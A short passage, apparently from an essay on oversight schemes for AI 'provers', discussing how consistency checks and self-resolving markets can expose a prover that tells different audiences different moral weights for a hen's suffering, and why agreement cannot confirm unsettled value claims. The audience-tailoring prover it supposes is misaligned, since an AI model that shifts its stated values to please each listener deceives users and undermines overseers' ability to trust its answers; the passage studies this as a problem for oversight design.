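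Consistency checks can also expose a prover that changes its values to suit its audience, such as one that tells an egg farmer that a hen's suffering counts a tenth as much as a person's and tells a vegetarian that it counts equally. But a prover that tells everyone "a tenth" is just as consistent as one that tells everyone "equally". A self-resolving market could make these two provers agree only if later forecasters had independent evidence about which weight is correct. Otherwise, it would predict where opinion among the provers will settle.

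Agreement among provers supports a claim only if they would be less likely to agree on it if it were false. For forecasts, a developer can estimate how often provers agree on false claims by checking questions that events have already settled. The developer can't do this for questions like how much weight to give a hen's suffering, because none of them have been settled.
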